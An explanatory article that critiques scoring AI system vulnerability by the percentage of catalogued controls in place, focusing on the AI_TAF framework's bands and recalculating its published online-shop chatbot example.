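# Scoring AI system vulnerability by the share of controls in place

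## What it means to rate vulnerability by counting controls

Some risk assessments count an AI system's safeguards to rate how vulnerable it is to attack or failure. The assessor takes a published list of recommended safeguards against a threat, checks which ones the system's owner has in place, and calculates what share of the list that is. The assessor then uses a scale to convert that share into a vulnerability level, from very high to low. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to decide what belongs on the list, what qualifies as "in place", and how well the percentage indicates whether an attack would succeed.

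The approach comes from information security, and *AI_TAF* (2025), a European framework for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, applies it to AI.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and controls in a shop's chatbot

A small online shop might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions and process orders. In risk assessment, the chatbot is an asset, something of value that its owner needs to protect. A threat is anything that could harm the asset. One example is data poisoning, in which someone slips false or malicious records into the data the chatbot learns from, and it starts giving wrong answers. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as the shop's failure to check customer reviews before adding them to the training data. The impact is the harm that follows, such as mistaken refunds or lost customers.

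A control is a technical, procedural or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a threat. The shop might run a validation step that rejects suspicious records, or write a policy on who may change the training data. A control catalogue is a published list of threats and the controls recommended against them. *AI_TAF* points assessors to the catalogues of OWASP (a non-profit that publishes software security guidance), ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) and NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

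Many assessments follow the international standard ISO/IEC 27005. In an earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security risk management* (2018), the assessor identifies the assets, then the threats to them, the existing controls, the remaining vulnerabilities, and the consequences if a threat exploits a vulnerability. The assessor then estimates how severe the consequences would be and how likely the incident is, and combines the two into a level of risk. Vulnerability is part of the likelihood estimate, which depends on how often the threat occurs, how easily an attacker could exploit the weaknesses, and how effectively the existing controls reduce them. Some methods, including AI_TAF, rate vulnerability separately from likelihood, and a count of controls can supply that rating.

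Each vulnerability rating applies to one asset and one threat. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that does not authenticate its users. The system can be highly vulnerable to someone posing as another user, while misuse of its resources can remain unlikely because there are few ways to misuse them. A single count of controls for the whole chatbot would not show this difference, so an assessor needs a separate count for each threat.

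All of this assumes an assessment that starts from assets. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Guidance on managing information security risks* (2022), describes both this approach and one that starts from events. It also introduces risk scenarios, which are chains of events that lead from a first cause to an unwanted consequence. Counting controls fits the asset-based approach far better, because the outcome of a scenario may depend on a single event in the chain.

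### Coverage, and three choices behind it

For one asset and one threat, let N be the number of available controls and k the number in place. Coverage is

c = k / N

which assessors usually give as a percentage. A scale then cuts the range from 0 to 100% into bands and attaches a vulnerability level to each. Higher coverage gives a lower level.

Suppose a catalogue lists eight controls against data poisoning and the shop has three of them. Coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%. Suppose also that vulnerability is rated in four equal bands: very high below 25% coverage, high from 25%, medium from 50% and low from 75%. The chatbot's vulnerability is therefore high. These figures are invented. The table shows how easily the rating changes while the chatbot stays the same.

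| What the assessor decides | k | N | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all listed controls, credit those installed | 3 | 8 | 37.5% | high |
| Drop two controls as irrelevant to this chatbot | 3 | 6 | 50% | medium |
| Credit one planned control as well | 4 | 8 | 50% | medium |
| Credit only controls that have passed a test | 1 | 8 | 12.5% | very high |
| Start the medium band at 35% instead of 50% | 3 | 8 | 37.5% | medium |

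The controls counted in N depend on the catalogue and on which ones the assessor considers relevant. A company that buys a finished model from a supplier has little use for controls on model training, and counting them would penalize it for not doing work it cannot do. But an owner who wants a better result can also exclude a control just because it is expensive. Catalogues also divide controls differently. One may list encryption as a single control while another separates encryption in storage from encryption in transit, so the same safeguards make up a different share of the total.

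The size of N also limits the scale, because c can take only N + 1 values. A threat with three available controls can have coverage of only 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so at least one level of a five-level scale can never be used. If the catalogue offers no controls for a threat, N is zero and coverage is undefined. This is a problem for new threats, because a threat nobody yet knows how to counter may well be the one that worries the owner most.

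Whether a control counts toward k depends on the evidence that it exists. ISO/IEC suggests identifying existing controls by reading the documentation, asking the people responsible, inspecting physical controls on site and reviewing audit results. These methods can give different answers, for example when a policy is documented but nobody follows it. Under the 2018 edition, assessors should also consider planned controls in the same way as those already implemented. This makes sense in an inventory that guides future spending, but a coverage figure calculated this way would include protection that the chatbot does not yet have.

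A count can also replace yes-or-no entries with weighted tests. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for continuous checks on AI systems, ties each risk to specific tests and gives every test a weight. In its example, an automated pre-release attempt to break through the model's restrictions has a weight of 0.50 in the user-interaction part of the score. A scan that checks whether files in the knowledge base have sensitivity labels has a weight of 0.35 in the data part. This method requires more evidence than ticking items on a list, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

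The boundaries between bands are the least supported choice in this method. Nothing in the formula makes 50% a better boundary than 45% or 60%. To base a boundary on evidence, an assessor would need to know how often attacks succeed at different levels of coverage, and with that data they would have less reason to count controls. ISO/IEC lists dependence on a subjective choice of scale as a disadvantage of qualitative analysis in general, and a percentage scale has the same problem.

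The three choices rest on an assumption built into the formula, that adding a control never makes the asset more vulnerable. This is usually reasonable, but ISO/IEC warns that a control that malfunctions, or that staff set up or use incorrectly, can itself be a vulnerability. For example, if the shop's validation tool accepts files from anyone and runs with full access to the training data, installing it raises coverage by one control but also gives an attacker a new way in.

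### Why the levels are only ranks

The levels on such a scale are ordinal. Very high is worse than high, and high is worse than medium, but the distances between levels are unknown and may not be equal.

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) describes four types of scale, in a scheme that goes back to S. S. Stevens's work of 1946. A nominal scale sorts things into classes, as blood types do, and an ordinal scale ranks them. An interval scale has equal steps, as temperature does, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as money does. An ordinal scale supports medians and percentiles, but averages need at least an interval scale. Schroeder and colleagues define "measurement" more strictly than Stevens did. They use the word only for interval and ratio scales and regard an ordinal scale as a ranking system. They point out that when an assessment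 places an organisation at "level 3", the 3 stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value.

When an assessor adds up levels, the result can depend on which numbers label them. Suppose two chatbots each face two threats, rated from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Chatbot A has levels 5 and 1, and chatbot B has levels 4 and 3. The totals are 6 and 7, so B looks worse. But the numbers only show the order of the levels, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 would show the same order. With those labels, A totals 11 and B still totals 7, so A looks worse even though neither chatbot has changed. With two threats each, the comparison holds under every labelling only if one chatbot's higher level is at least as high as the other's higher level, and its lower level is at least as high as the other's lower level. Multiplying levels has the same problem, and *AI_TAF*, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and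 impact, describes the product as an ordinal index for setting priorities.

Coverage is a different kind of number from the vulnerability level derived from it. It has a true zero, and six controls out of ten are twice as many as three. Schroeder and colleagues would call such a percentage a measure, since its meaning does not depend on the assessment around it. But it measures controls, so a chatbot with 60% coverage is not necessarily half as vulnerable as one with 30%.

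Turning the percentage into a level also discards information. On the four-band scale above, 26% and 49% receive the same level, while 49% and 51% receive different ones. An assessor can avoid this loss by reporting k and N along with the level, so the reader can see how close the result is to a boundary.

### Controls that exist and controls that work

In NIST's guidance, Schroeder and colleagues distinguish between having a control and benefiting from it. Implementation measures track the progress of specific controls, while effectiveness measures evaluate how well controls work and whether they meet the desired outcomes. The percentage of systems with up-to-date patches is an implementation measure. To measure effectiveness, they suggest charting, over five years, the share of security incidents caused by badly configured access controls. The patch figure requires an inventory, whereas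 the chart requires five years of incident records and someone who can trace each incident to its cause.

Coverage is an implementation measure. NIST considers such measures useful for tracking progress, and says evaluation can be as simple as comparing the percentage of controls implemented with a target. It expects organisations to focus more on effectiveness once implementation is complete, but never to stop using implementation measures entirely, because they record what is in place and what still needs work. A coverage scale goes further by treating the percentage of controls implemented as a level of vulnerability, which requires separate justification.

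Under NIST's procedures, assessors should go beyond checking that a control is present and determine how far it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2021) states that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". NIST kept this aim in the final version (NIST, 2022).

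The shop's data validation can meet some of these conditions but not others. The owner may have installed the tool with a threshold so loose that it accepts every record, which is a fault of implementation. The threshold may be right, but a software update may have switched the tool off in March without anyone noticing. Or the tool may run every day as designed but let poisoned reviews through because they look like ordinary ones. A count based only on whether the shop has installed data validation gives it the same credit in all three cases.

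An assessor can narrow the gap by counting in k only the controls that pass all three checks. Schroeder and colleagues accept that an effectiveness assessment can be yes-or-no, so the formula doesn't need to change. But scoring then takes much more work, because each control must be tested. Even then, a control that stops nearly every attack counts the same as one that stops a few, provided both pass.

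AI risk assessment frameworks have tended not to cover mitigation risk. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 frameworks collected in November 2022, nine of them from government agencies. They sorted the risks covered into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and mitigation risk. Almost all the entries in their table include vulnerability, but very few include mitigation risk. One that does is the New South Wales government's AI assurance framework.

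### Why assessors count anyway

An assessment of the ISO/IEC 27005 type already requires a list of existing controls, so calculating the coverage figure takes little extra work if a catalogue is available. A small company can do it without hiring anyone to attack its chatbot.

A count can also be repeatable. Two assessors who use the same catalogue, the same rule for relevance and the same standard of evidence should reach the same k and N, whereas two experts asked for a general rating of "high" or "medium" may well differ. Schroeder and colleagues list not depending on who does the measuring as one characteristic of a sound measure. They also observe that category ratings are easier to produce than quantitative ones but require everyone to understand the scale in the same way. The repeatability of a count therefore depends on written rules for what to include. Without them, the percentage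 hides disagreement between assessors that verbal ratings would have shown.

Perhaps the strongest reason to count controls is that it requires no attack data. Quantitative risk analysis mostly relies on records of past incidents, and ISO/IEC notes that such records are lacking for new risks. The owner of a new chatbot, for example, has no history of poisoning attempts from which to calculate a rate. ISO/IEC also warns that numbers without auditable facts behind them create an "illusion of worth and accuracy". This warning applies to coverage too, because a score of 37.5% means that exactly three of eight controls are in place but gives only a vague indication of the danger from poisoned data.

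Finally, counting controls produces a list of the missing ones, which the owner can start on immediately. An expert's verdict of "high vulnerability" includes such a list only if the expert writes one. However, the formula does not show which control to add first. Each missing control would add the same 1/N to coverage, so an owner who wants a better level has a reason to begin with the cheapest, which may not be the most useful.

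Other ratings start from flaws or incidents instead of safeguards. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to deal with first, gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and sorts them into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The more often a group appears in the reports, the higher its likelihood score, on a scale from 0 to 5. Toxic or misleading output has the most incidents, with 66, and training data poisoning has 31. *CORTEX* then combines likelihood with impact and adjusts the result for the setting, including the risk left over after safeguards. Unlike a count of controls, this rating is based on things that went wrong. However, the reports include only failures that people noticed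 and wrote down, they don't show how many systems ran without trouble, and the incidents in the table of groups add up to only 624. The likelihood score is also the same for every system owner, whether or not they check their training data, because an owner's safeguards enter only through the later adjustments.

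## The AI_TAF scale: five levels from one percentage

AI_TAF, the AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework, converts the share of controls in place into one of five vulnerability levels. Eleni Seralidou, Kitty Kioskli, Theofanis Fotis and Nineta Polemi published it in June 2025 in the *Computers* journal article *AI_TAF*. The European Commission funded the work through FAITH, a four-year project that began in January 2024. FAITH aims to develop and validate ways of measuring and reducing the risks of AI, according to *Building trust in AI from development to deployment* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. It has seven large pilots, in robotics, education, media, transport, healthcare, active ageing and industrial processes.

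Kioskli and Polemi had already worked on a forerunner of AI_TAF, presented in *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework* (Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). It proposed adding users' attitudes and values to NIST's approach to AI risk. The framework was conceptual and relied on workshops, conversations with users and automated checks of fairness, accuracy and robustness. AI_TAF still covers people, by rating the maturity of the team behind each asset, but also provides scales that an assessor can fill in.

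### Six phases, and a rating for each asset and threat

An AI_TAF assessment has six phases, based on ISO/IEC 27005, which the assessor repeats at each stage of the system's life, from design to deployment. In the first phase, called cartography, the assessor records the system's purpose, how critical it is, its assets, who is responsible for them and which controls are already in place. In the second, the assessor identifies the threats to each asset and rates how often each one occurs, from once every ten years (low) to twice a year (very high). The assessor then assesses the harm each threat could do to qualities such as fairness and robustness in the third phase, and vulnerability in the fourth. In the fifth, the assessor multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact and adjusts the result for the people involved. In the last phase, the assessor chooses further controls and training.

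Seralidou and colleagues rate vulnerability separately for each asset and threat, so a system with four assets that each face seven threats needs 28 ratings, and new ones at the next stage of its life. The value of k comes from the controls recorded in the first phase, and N comes from the catalogues. One control can count against several threats. In the list that Seralidou and colleagues take from OWASP, rate limiting appears against both overloading and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, so an owner who limits the rate of queries raises coverage for both threats.

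During the vulnerability phase, the assessor can also run scans, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and checks on whether staff fall for deception. But the scale doesn't use the findings, so coverage stays the same even if a tester gets past every control on the list.

AI_TAF also assumes that the system runs on secure infrastructure and that its data sources are certified, which should make threats such as data poisoning less likely. If either assumption is false, the percentage doesn't change.

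### The published bands

The scale gives each level a verbal description and a range of percentages. AI_TAF ranks "substantial" above "medium".

| Vulnerability level | Share of available controls in place | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (5) | None | 0% |
| High (4) | Very few | <20–40% |
| Substantial (3) | Few | <40–60% |
| Medium (2) | Many | >60–80% |
| Low (1) | Most | >80–99% |

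The table has no clear level for coverage of 10%, because "very high" applies only to no coverage and the next range seems to begin at 20%. Full coverage has no level either, because the last range stops at 99%. Coverage of 40% falls into both "high" and "substantial", since one range ends there and the other begins there.

The signs before the numbers make the ranges ambiguous. If "<20–40%" means anything above zero and up to 40%, then 10% coverage gives a high level. If the sign is a mistake and the band runs from 20% to 40%, then 10% has no level.

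A third possibility is that each range shows where the limit may lie. High would then mean coverage below a limit between 20% and 40%, and low would mean coverage above one between 80% and 99%. This would explain why the signs change direction partway down the table. It would also give a level to both 10% (high) and 100% (low). Seralidou and colleagues use a similar phrase, "less than 80–90%", for stricter bands in critical systems, which perhaps supports this reading. But assessors would have to choose their own limits, and some choices create new gaps. If an assessor sets the limit for substantial at 40% and for medium at 80%, a system with 60% coverage has no level.

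An assessor can repair the scale by writing down a complete rule before counting. The following one stays close to the published wording:

- very high if c = 0
- high if 0 < c ≤ 40%
- substantial if 40% < c ≤ 60%
- medium if 60% < c ≤ 80%
- low if c > 80%

Every percentage now has exactly one level. But another assessor could reasonably put 10% under very high, to make the top band as wide as the others. The two assessors would then score a system at 10% as 4 and 5 respectively. Because AI_TAF multiplies this number by threat and impact, the second assessor's initial risk score would be a quarter higher.

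The repaired rule also makes it very easy to leave the top level. An owner who installs one of 20 available controls has 5% coverage, which lowers the vulnerability level from very high to high. It stays there until the owner has installed nine.

The verbal descriptions can mislead too. Five controls out of nine is 56%, yet this counts as "few" on the scale. An assessor who goes by the words might well choose "many" and record a medium level instead of the substantial level that the percentage gives.

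### What happens when the list is short

Catalogues often recommend only a few controls against a threat. Of the seven threats that Seralidou and colleagues list for a shop's chatbot, five have at most five controls. The table shows which levels are possible with such short lists. It omits zero and full coverage, which are possible with a list of any length.

| Available controls | Possible partial coverage | Level on the published scale |
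|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | substantial |
| 3 | 33%, 67% | high, medium |
| 4 | 25%, 50%, 75% | high, substantial, medium |
| 5 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | every value is on the edge of a band; medium at best |
| 6 | 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% | unclear, high, substantial, medium, low |

With three controls in total, no system can be rated substantial, and an owner who goes from one control in place to two moves straight from high to medium. With eight, the same step raises the share from 12.5% to 25%, both of which are high under the repaired rule.

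When a system's list has five controls or fewer, missing even one, however minor, makes its level medium at best, because low requires more than 80% coverage and four out of five is exactly 80%. Only full coverage would exceed 80%, and the published scale has no level for it. Read literally, the scale never rates a system with such a short list as low.

A sixth control makes low reachable, since five out of six is 83%, but it also creates the gap at the bottom, since one out of six is 17%. Both changes happen at six because 1/N is below 20%, and (N − 1)/N is above 80%, only when N is greater than 5. A list of five or fewer controls therefore avoids the gap but can't reach low. A rule for 0–20% and 100% solves both problems, but it doesn't make the steps between possible values any smaller.

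### The same coverage with other cut-offs

Seralidou and colleagues give no data or source for the cut-offs. They present the scale as a proposal based on the percentage of controls in place, and state that they created and analysed no new data for the article. They may have started with five bands of equal width, since the boundaries fall at 20, 40, 60 and 80, but they don't say so.

Some of the researchers who developed AI_TAF had used very different cut-offs before. *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology* (Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi, 2024), a method for managing security risks in small companies, rates people on five levels with the ranges 1–4, 5–20, 21–79, 80–95 and 96–100. The three credit the scales to a 2020 paper by Kioskli and Polemi. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has the same ranges, except that its lowest starts at 0.

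HRM rates a company's computer users on traits such as vigilance, resilience and technical skill, and rates potential attackers on their personality, behaviour and abilities. A person who scores between 5 and 20 is "basic", and one who scores 96 or more is "sophisticated". A high score lowers the estimated risk if the person is a user and raises it if the person is an attacker.

HRM's ranges describe how capable a person is, while AI_TAF's describe what share of a list of controls is in place. Applying both to the same coverage figures shows how much the choice of cut-offs alone changes the vulnerability level, but not which set is right. The comparison has to reverse the NIST ranges so that the highest coverage gives the lowest vulnerability. It uses the earlier example of the shop, which has eight controls available against data poisoning.

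| Controls in place | Coverage | AI_TAF bands | NIST ranges, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | very high | very high |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | unclear | high |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | high | substantial |
| 3 of 8 | 37.5% | high | substantial |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | substantial | substantial |
| 5 of 8 | 62.5% | medium | substantial |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | medium | substantial |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | low | medium |
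| 8 of 8 | 100% | not stated | low |

The two sets clearly agree only at zero and at 50%. AI_TAF is stricter below 50% and more lenient above it. The shop, with three controls, is high under AI_TAF and substantial under the NIST ranges. With seven, it would be low under AI_TAF and medium under the NIST ranges.

The NIST ranges also hide most of the owner's progress. When the owner goes from two controls to six, coverage triples but the NIST level stays at substantial, while the AI_TAF level falls from high through substantial to medium. AI_TAF's bands are therefore more useful for tracking work on controls, but neither scale measures whether the shop is less open to poisoned data at each step.

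Under the NIST ranges, the lowest level requires near-complete coverage. An owner missing one control would need a list of 25 to reach it, because 24 out of 25 is 96%. In AI_TAF, a list of six is enough. The NIST ranges, too, have small gaps between whole percentages. Five controls out of 24 is 20.8%, which falls between 20 and 21, but rounding to the nearest whole number solves this.

### Ways to justify a cut-off

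Five levels of equal width are the simplest option. They need no data, anyone can check them, and an owner can't easily move a boundary to suit a particular system. But they give every 20 points of coverage the same weight, and there is no reason to expect the first fifth of the list of controls to protect a system as much as the last fifth. Equal widths are a reasonable convention for reporting how much of the list an owner has completed, but they need further support as a measure of vulnerability.

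A scale's designers can also ask experts to agree on the boundaries. In the Delphi method, an established way to do this, experts give their judgments separately, see feedback from the group and revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers could describe systems with different sets of controls, without showing the percentages, and ask each expert for a vulnerability level. They would place a boundary where most experts change their answer. If the experts disagree widely about systems near 60% coverage, a sharp boundary there would be hard to defend. Agreement would make the scale easier to accept but would not prove it accurate, because the experts may all be relying on the same few known attacks.

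Tests provide more direct evidence. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) derives its proposed bands for deployment decisions from the distribution of test results. An organisation starts from baseline rates for a set of vulnerabilities in how models reason. It then runs its own tests to estimate how susceptible its type of model is and how much each mitigation helps, and calculates the remaining risk. The bands are a starting point, and the paper advises recalibrating them for each domain.

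These tests also found that prompts focused on verification had a median effect of −0.32 on one vulnerability, labelled CCS-5, where a negative number means that the mitigation backfired. The paper advises against such prompts for most of the model architectures tested and prefers protecting the knowledge base and controlling what the model retrieves from it. A count of controls would have credited the prompts like any other safeguard, on the assumption that adding a control never makes an asset more vulnerable.

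To calibrate AI_TAF's bands with attack data, researchers would need to run the same attacks on many systems with known coverage against the same threat, then compare the success rates. A sharp drop in the success rate at around 60% coverage would be a good reason to put a boundary there. If the rate fell gradually as coverage rose, the boundary would still be a convention, though the order of the levels would have some support. If the rate didn't fall, the scale would not be measuring vulnerability to that threat.

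Such a study would need many attacks. In the worked example in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, an automated tool got malicious prompts through in three of ten attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 11% to 60%. Researchers would need nearly 300 independent attempts at each level of coverage to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Incident records could replace the attacks, but only if they showed which controls each system had at the time.

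A cut-off can also mark the point at which a decision changes. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, gives the example in its *user guide* of the payment card industry's security standard. Merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. The difference between 3.9 and 4.0 may mean little technically, but it determines whether the merchant complies. The guide also warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk, because it measures severity, so a clear rule for action doesn't make the score a good measure of risk.

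*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* uses a pass mark of 0.80 in the same way. In its example, the data protection part of the system scores 0.85 and passes, while the user interaction part scores 0.77 and fails. Half of the user interaction score comes from a prompt attack test, in which the system blocked seven of ten attempts. If it had blocked eight, that part would have scored 0.82 and passed. The pass mark makes the decision clear, but with so few attempts, the decision can depend on chance.

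An owner can use costs to decide whether to add a control. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful poisoning attack would cost the shop €10,000 and the next control costs €500 a year. The control pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability of a successful attack by more than 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points. To turn this result into a coverage boundary, the owner must know how much each additional control reduces that probability. The percentage of controls in place doesn't show this, so the owner again needs tests or incident records. In AI_TAF, vulnerability also affects decisions indirectly, because owners use the final risk level to decide what to treat. Crossing the same vulnerability boundary can therefore change the decision for one threat but not for another.

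Of these justifications, only equal width fits the published numbers for AI_TAF's current bands, and only in part, because the "very high" band covers a single point.

### Validation and FAITH's later publications

Seralidou and colleagues acknowledge that much of the validation is still to be done. They plan to try AI_TAF in live projects, apply it to high-risk systems and compare it with other frameworks. They also call for extensive workshops to reach consensus on the scales for rating the maturity of AI teams. They describe the scoring of teams as heuristic and want to validate it with behavioural and organisational data. They announce no comparable plan to validate the coverage bands, although the live projects could provide some of the evidence.

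FAITH's first progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, covers January 2024 to June 2025. It describes a first version of the framework, with more than 50 metrics and indicators, and accompanying digital tools. People from all seven pilots took part in workshops and dry runs, and the project used their feedback to improve the requirements and make the tools easier to use. Such exercises can show whether assessors understand a scale and can fill it in. The report mentions no comparison of coverage levels with the results of attacks.

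The most detailed validation is of how people are assessed. *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire tool that supplies the team maturity scores for AI_TAF. The researchers refined the questions in workshops, then used scripts to submit invented profiles. Of ten attacker profiles at the lowest input level, the tool classed nine as "insufficient" and one as "basic". Team scores also rose with the experience level in the invented profiles. These results show that the software ranks its inputs in the intended order, but not that teams with higher scores have fewer incidents.

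A European healthcare provider also tried the tool, and one team scored 3.9 out of 5 and another 3.5. Three months after the provider acted on the results, scores in the weaker areas had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but the teams were assessing themselves. Kioskli and colleagues list self-reporting as a limitation, along with the short period covered by the evidence linking maturity to outcomes such as fewer incidents. They plan to check scores against incident logs and may use the Delphi method in the next round of validation. These plans are for the questionnaires, though both methods would also suit the coverage bands.

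In other FAITH work, *Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection*, Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues (2026) applied the framework's first four phases to a fact-checking assistant. They listed which controls apply but reported no coverage percentage or vulnerability level. For the framework's first version, they cite a 2025 FAITH document, "FAITH Methodological Framework and Requirements Analysis v1", which CORDIS lists among the project's public results in *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*.

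The project has also built TrustGuard, a tool to help assessors identify threats and estimate risks. Its developer, the Greek company ATC, describes it as checklist-based on an undated page titled *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*. ATC adds that many assessment frameworks still have difficulty with generative AI, which brings risks such as invented facts and misuse. It wants a future framework to show which missing controls would have the greatest expected effect on trustworthiness in a particular use, so it would have to estimate what each control contributes.

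## An online shop's chatbot: the published example recalculated

Seralidou and colleagues demonstrate AI_TAF on one system, a small online shop's customer-support chatbot. They chose it because it is easy to follow, but acknowledge that it lacks the complexity of a healthcare or finance system. They print almost every input, so a reader can redo the assessment. Redoing it reveals several mismatches between the article's tables, one of which changes which threats the shop should treat immediately.

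The assessment covers the chatbot in operation, when a single administrator runs it. The shop cares about fairness and about robustness, which means that the chatbot works correctly under different conditions. The shop has four controls in place: data validation, a data policy, encryption of sensitive data, and API security, which protects the interface through which other software reaches the chatbot.

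### Recounting the controls

The assessor takes seven threats and their controls from OWASP's AI Exchange. Manipulation means deceiving the model with crafted inputs or prompts. Model evasion is similar, but targets AI-based security mechanisms such as spam filters. In model inversion, an attacker recovers private training data from the model's predictions. The other threats are data poisoning, model extraction, overloading and bias inherited from the training data.

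The article lists six controls against data poisoning: data validation, secure curation of datasets, outlier detection, access control for training data, a data management policy and "use of tools". The shop has data validation and a data management policy. Its API security is one of five controls listed against model extraction, and its encryption is one of three against model inversion. None of the shop's controls is listed for the other four threats.

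The table below gives the recounted coverage and the resulting level under the repaired rule from the previous section. The last two columns show the levels that *AI_TAF* gives in its vulnerability assessment and in its risk summary.

| Threat | Controls in place | Coverage | Recounted level | Vulnerability assessment | Risk summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 0 of 8 | 0% | very high | very high | very high |
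| Data poisoning | 2 of 6 | 33% | high | substantial | high |
| Model evasion | 0 of 3 | 0% | very high | very high | substantial |
| Model extraction | 1 of 5 | 20% | high | high | high |
| Model inversion | 1 of 3 | 33% | high | high | high |
| Inherited bias | 0 of 4 | 0% | very high | very high | very high |
| Overloading | 0 of 4 | 0% | very high | very high | very high |

The two printed columns give different levels for data poisoning and model evasion. For data poisoning, the difference may come from "use of tools", which is too vague to count as a control. Without it, the shop has two of five controls, or 40%, which falls in both the high and substantial ranges as published. Either printed level is defensible, depending on how the assessor counts.

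The shop's vulnerability to model evasion is very high in the vulnerability assessment but "substantial" in the risk summary. Very high is correct, because the shop has none of the three listed controls. No count of controls could give "substantial", which requires between 40% and 60%, because one control out of three gives 33% and two give 67%.

### From three levels to a risk score

AI_TAF combines three levels, each from 1 to 5, into a score for each threat:

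Risk (R) = Threat (T) × Vulnerability (V) × Impact (I)

The threat level is how often the assessor expects the threat to occur. The impact level is how badly the threat would affect each quality the shop cares about, on average. That average is already doubtful because impact levels are only ranks. The product of the three inputs runs from 1 to 125, and AI_TAF divides it into four risk levels: low (1–24), medium (25–50), high (51–75) and very high (76–125). Unlike the input scales, the risk scale has no "substantial" level.

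For data poisoning, the assessor expects two attempts a year (5), finds few controls in place (4) and judges the impact high (4). The score is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, which is very high. The next table repeats the calculation for every threat, using the printed threat and impact levels and the recounted vulnerability.

| Threat | T × V × I | Score | Risk level | Printed score and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
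| Manipulation | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 | very high | 125, very high |
| Data poisoning | 5 × 4 × 4 | 80 | very high | 80, very high |
| Model evasion | 4 × 5 × 2 | 40 | medium | 24, low |
| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 | 32 | medium | 32, very high |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 | low | 16, low |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 | 20 | low | 20, low |
| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 | 30 | medium | 30, medium |

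Model evasion rises from low to medium once its vulnerability is corrected. The article correctly scores model extraction at 32, which is medium on AI_TAF's own scale, but labels it very high. This looks like a slip, but it affects the final result.

Inherited bias scores low for a different reason. The assessor gave it the lowest threat level, which stands for one occurrence in ten years. That scale suits attacks, which happen on particular days. A model that learned from biased data could treat some customers unfairly every day, so a once-a-decade rate is hard to interpret. With a threat level of 5, the same bias would score 100.

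### Adjusting for the administrator and the attackers

AI_TAF then adjusts the risk level according to the maturity of the team responsible for the asset, which it rates from low to very high. The risk falls by one level if the team's maturity is medium or above, and otherwise rises by one. The bar for a reduction is low, since *AI_TAF* describes a medium team as having "significant gaps" in its maturity.

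If the organisation also knows how skilled its attackers are, it can calculate a final risk level by comparing them with the team:

- if the team and the attackers have the same level, the final risk is R
- if the team's level is higher, the final risk is one level below R
- if the team's level is lower, the final risk is one level above R

In the example, the administrator's maturity is high and the attackers' skill is very high, a rating based on criminal investigations of earlier incidents. Each final level should therefore be one step above the starting level. The text introduces this adjustment as a further refinement, which suggests that it starts from the team-adjusted level, but the formula uses the original R.

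The printed results follow the formula. Overloading starts at medium, and its printed final level is substantial, one step higher on a five-level scale. Starting from the team-adjusted level would have given medium at most. The team-adjusted column also contains an error, because it lists overloading as "very low", which isn't on the risk scale. The entry should be low, one step down from medium.

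The team adjustment therefore has no effect once the attackers' skill is known, because the team's maturity matters only through the comparison, which ignores the size of the gap. Against very highly skilled attackers, the final risk is the same whether the administrator's maturity is low or high, which is odd for a framework meant to give people more weight.

The team and attacker ratings also measure different things. In trustSense, the questionnaire tool for AI_TAF, Kioskli and colleagues rate teams on qualities such as ethics, collaboration and openness to interventions, and attackers on persistence, adaptability, technical expertise and resources. A team and an attacker can both be rated "high" without being evenly matched. In the example, the attackers' skill also raises the risk of inherited bias from low to medium, although the chatbot can inherit bias without any attacker.

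The shop's management has decided to treat very high final risks at once, postpone high ones until next year and accept the rest. The table applies this rule to the printed and the recalculated levels. The highest possible level is "very high".

| Threat | Printed final level | Printed outcome | Recalculated final level | Recalculated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | very high | treat at once | very high | treat at once |
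| Data poisoning | very high | treat at once | very high | treat at once |
| Model extraction | very high | treat at once | high | next year |
| Model evasion | medium | absorb | high | next year |
| Overloading | substantial | absorb | high | next year |
| Model inversion | medium | absorb | medium | absorb |
| Inherited bias | medium | absorb | medium | absorb |

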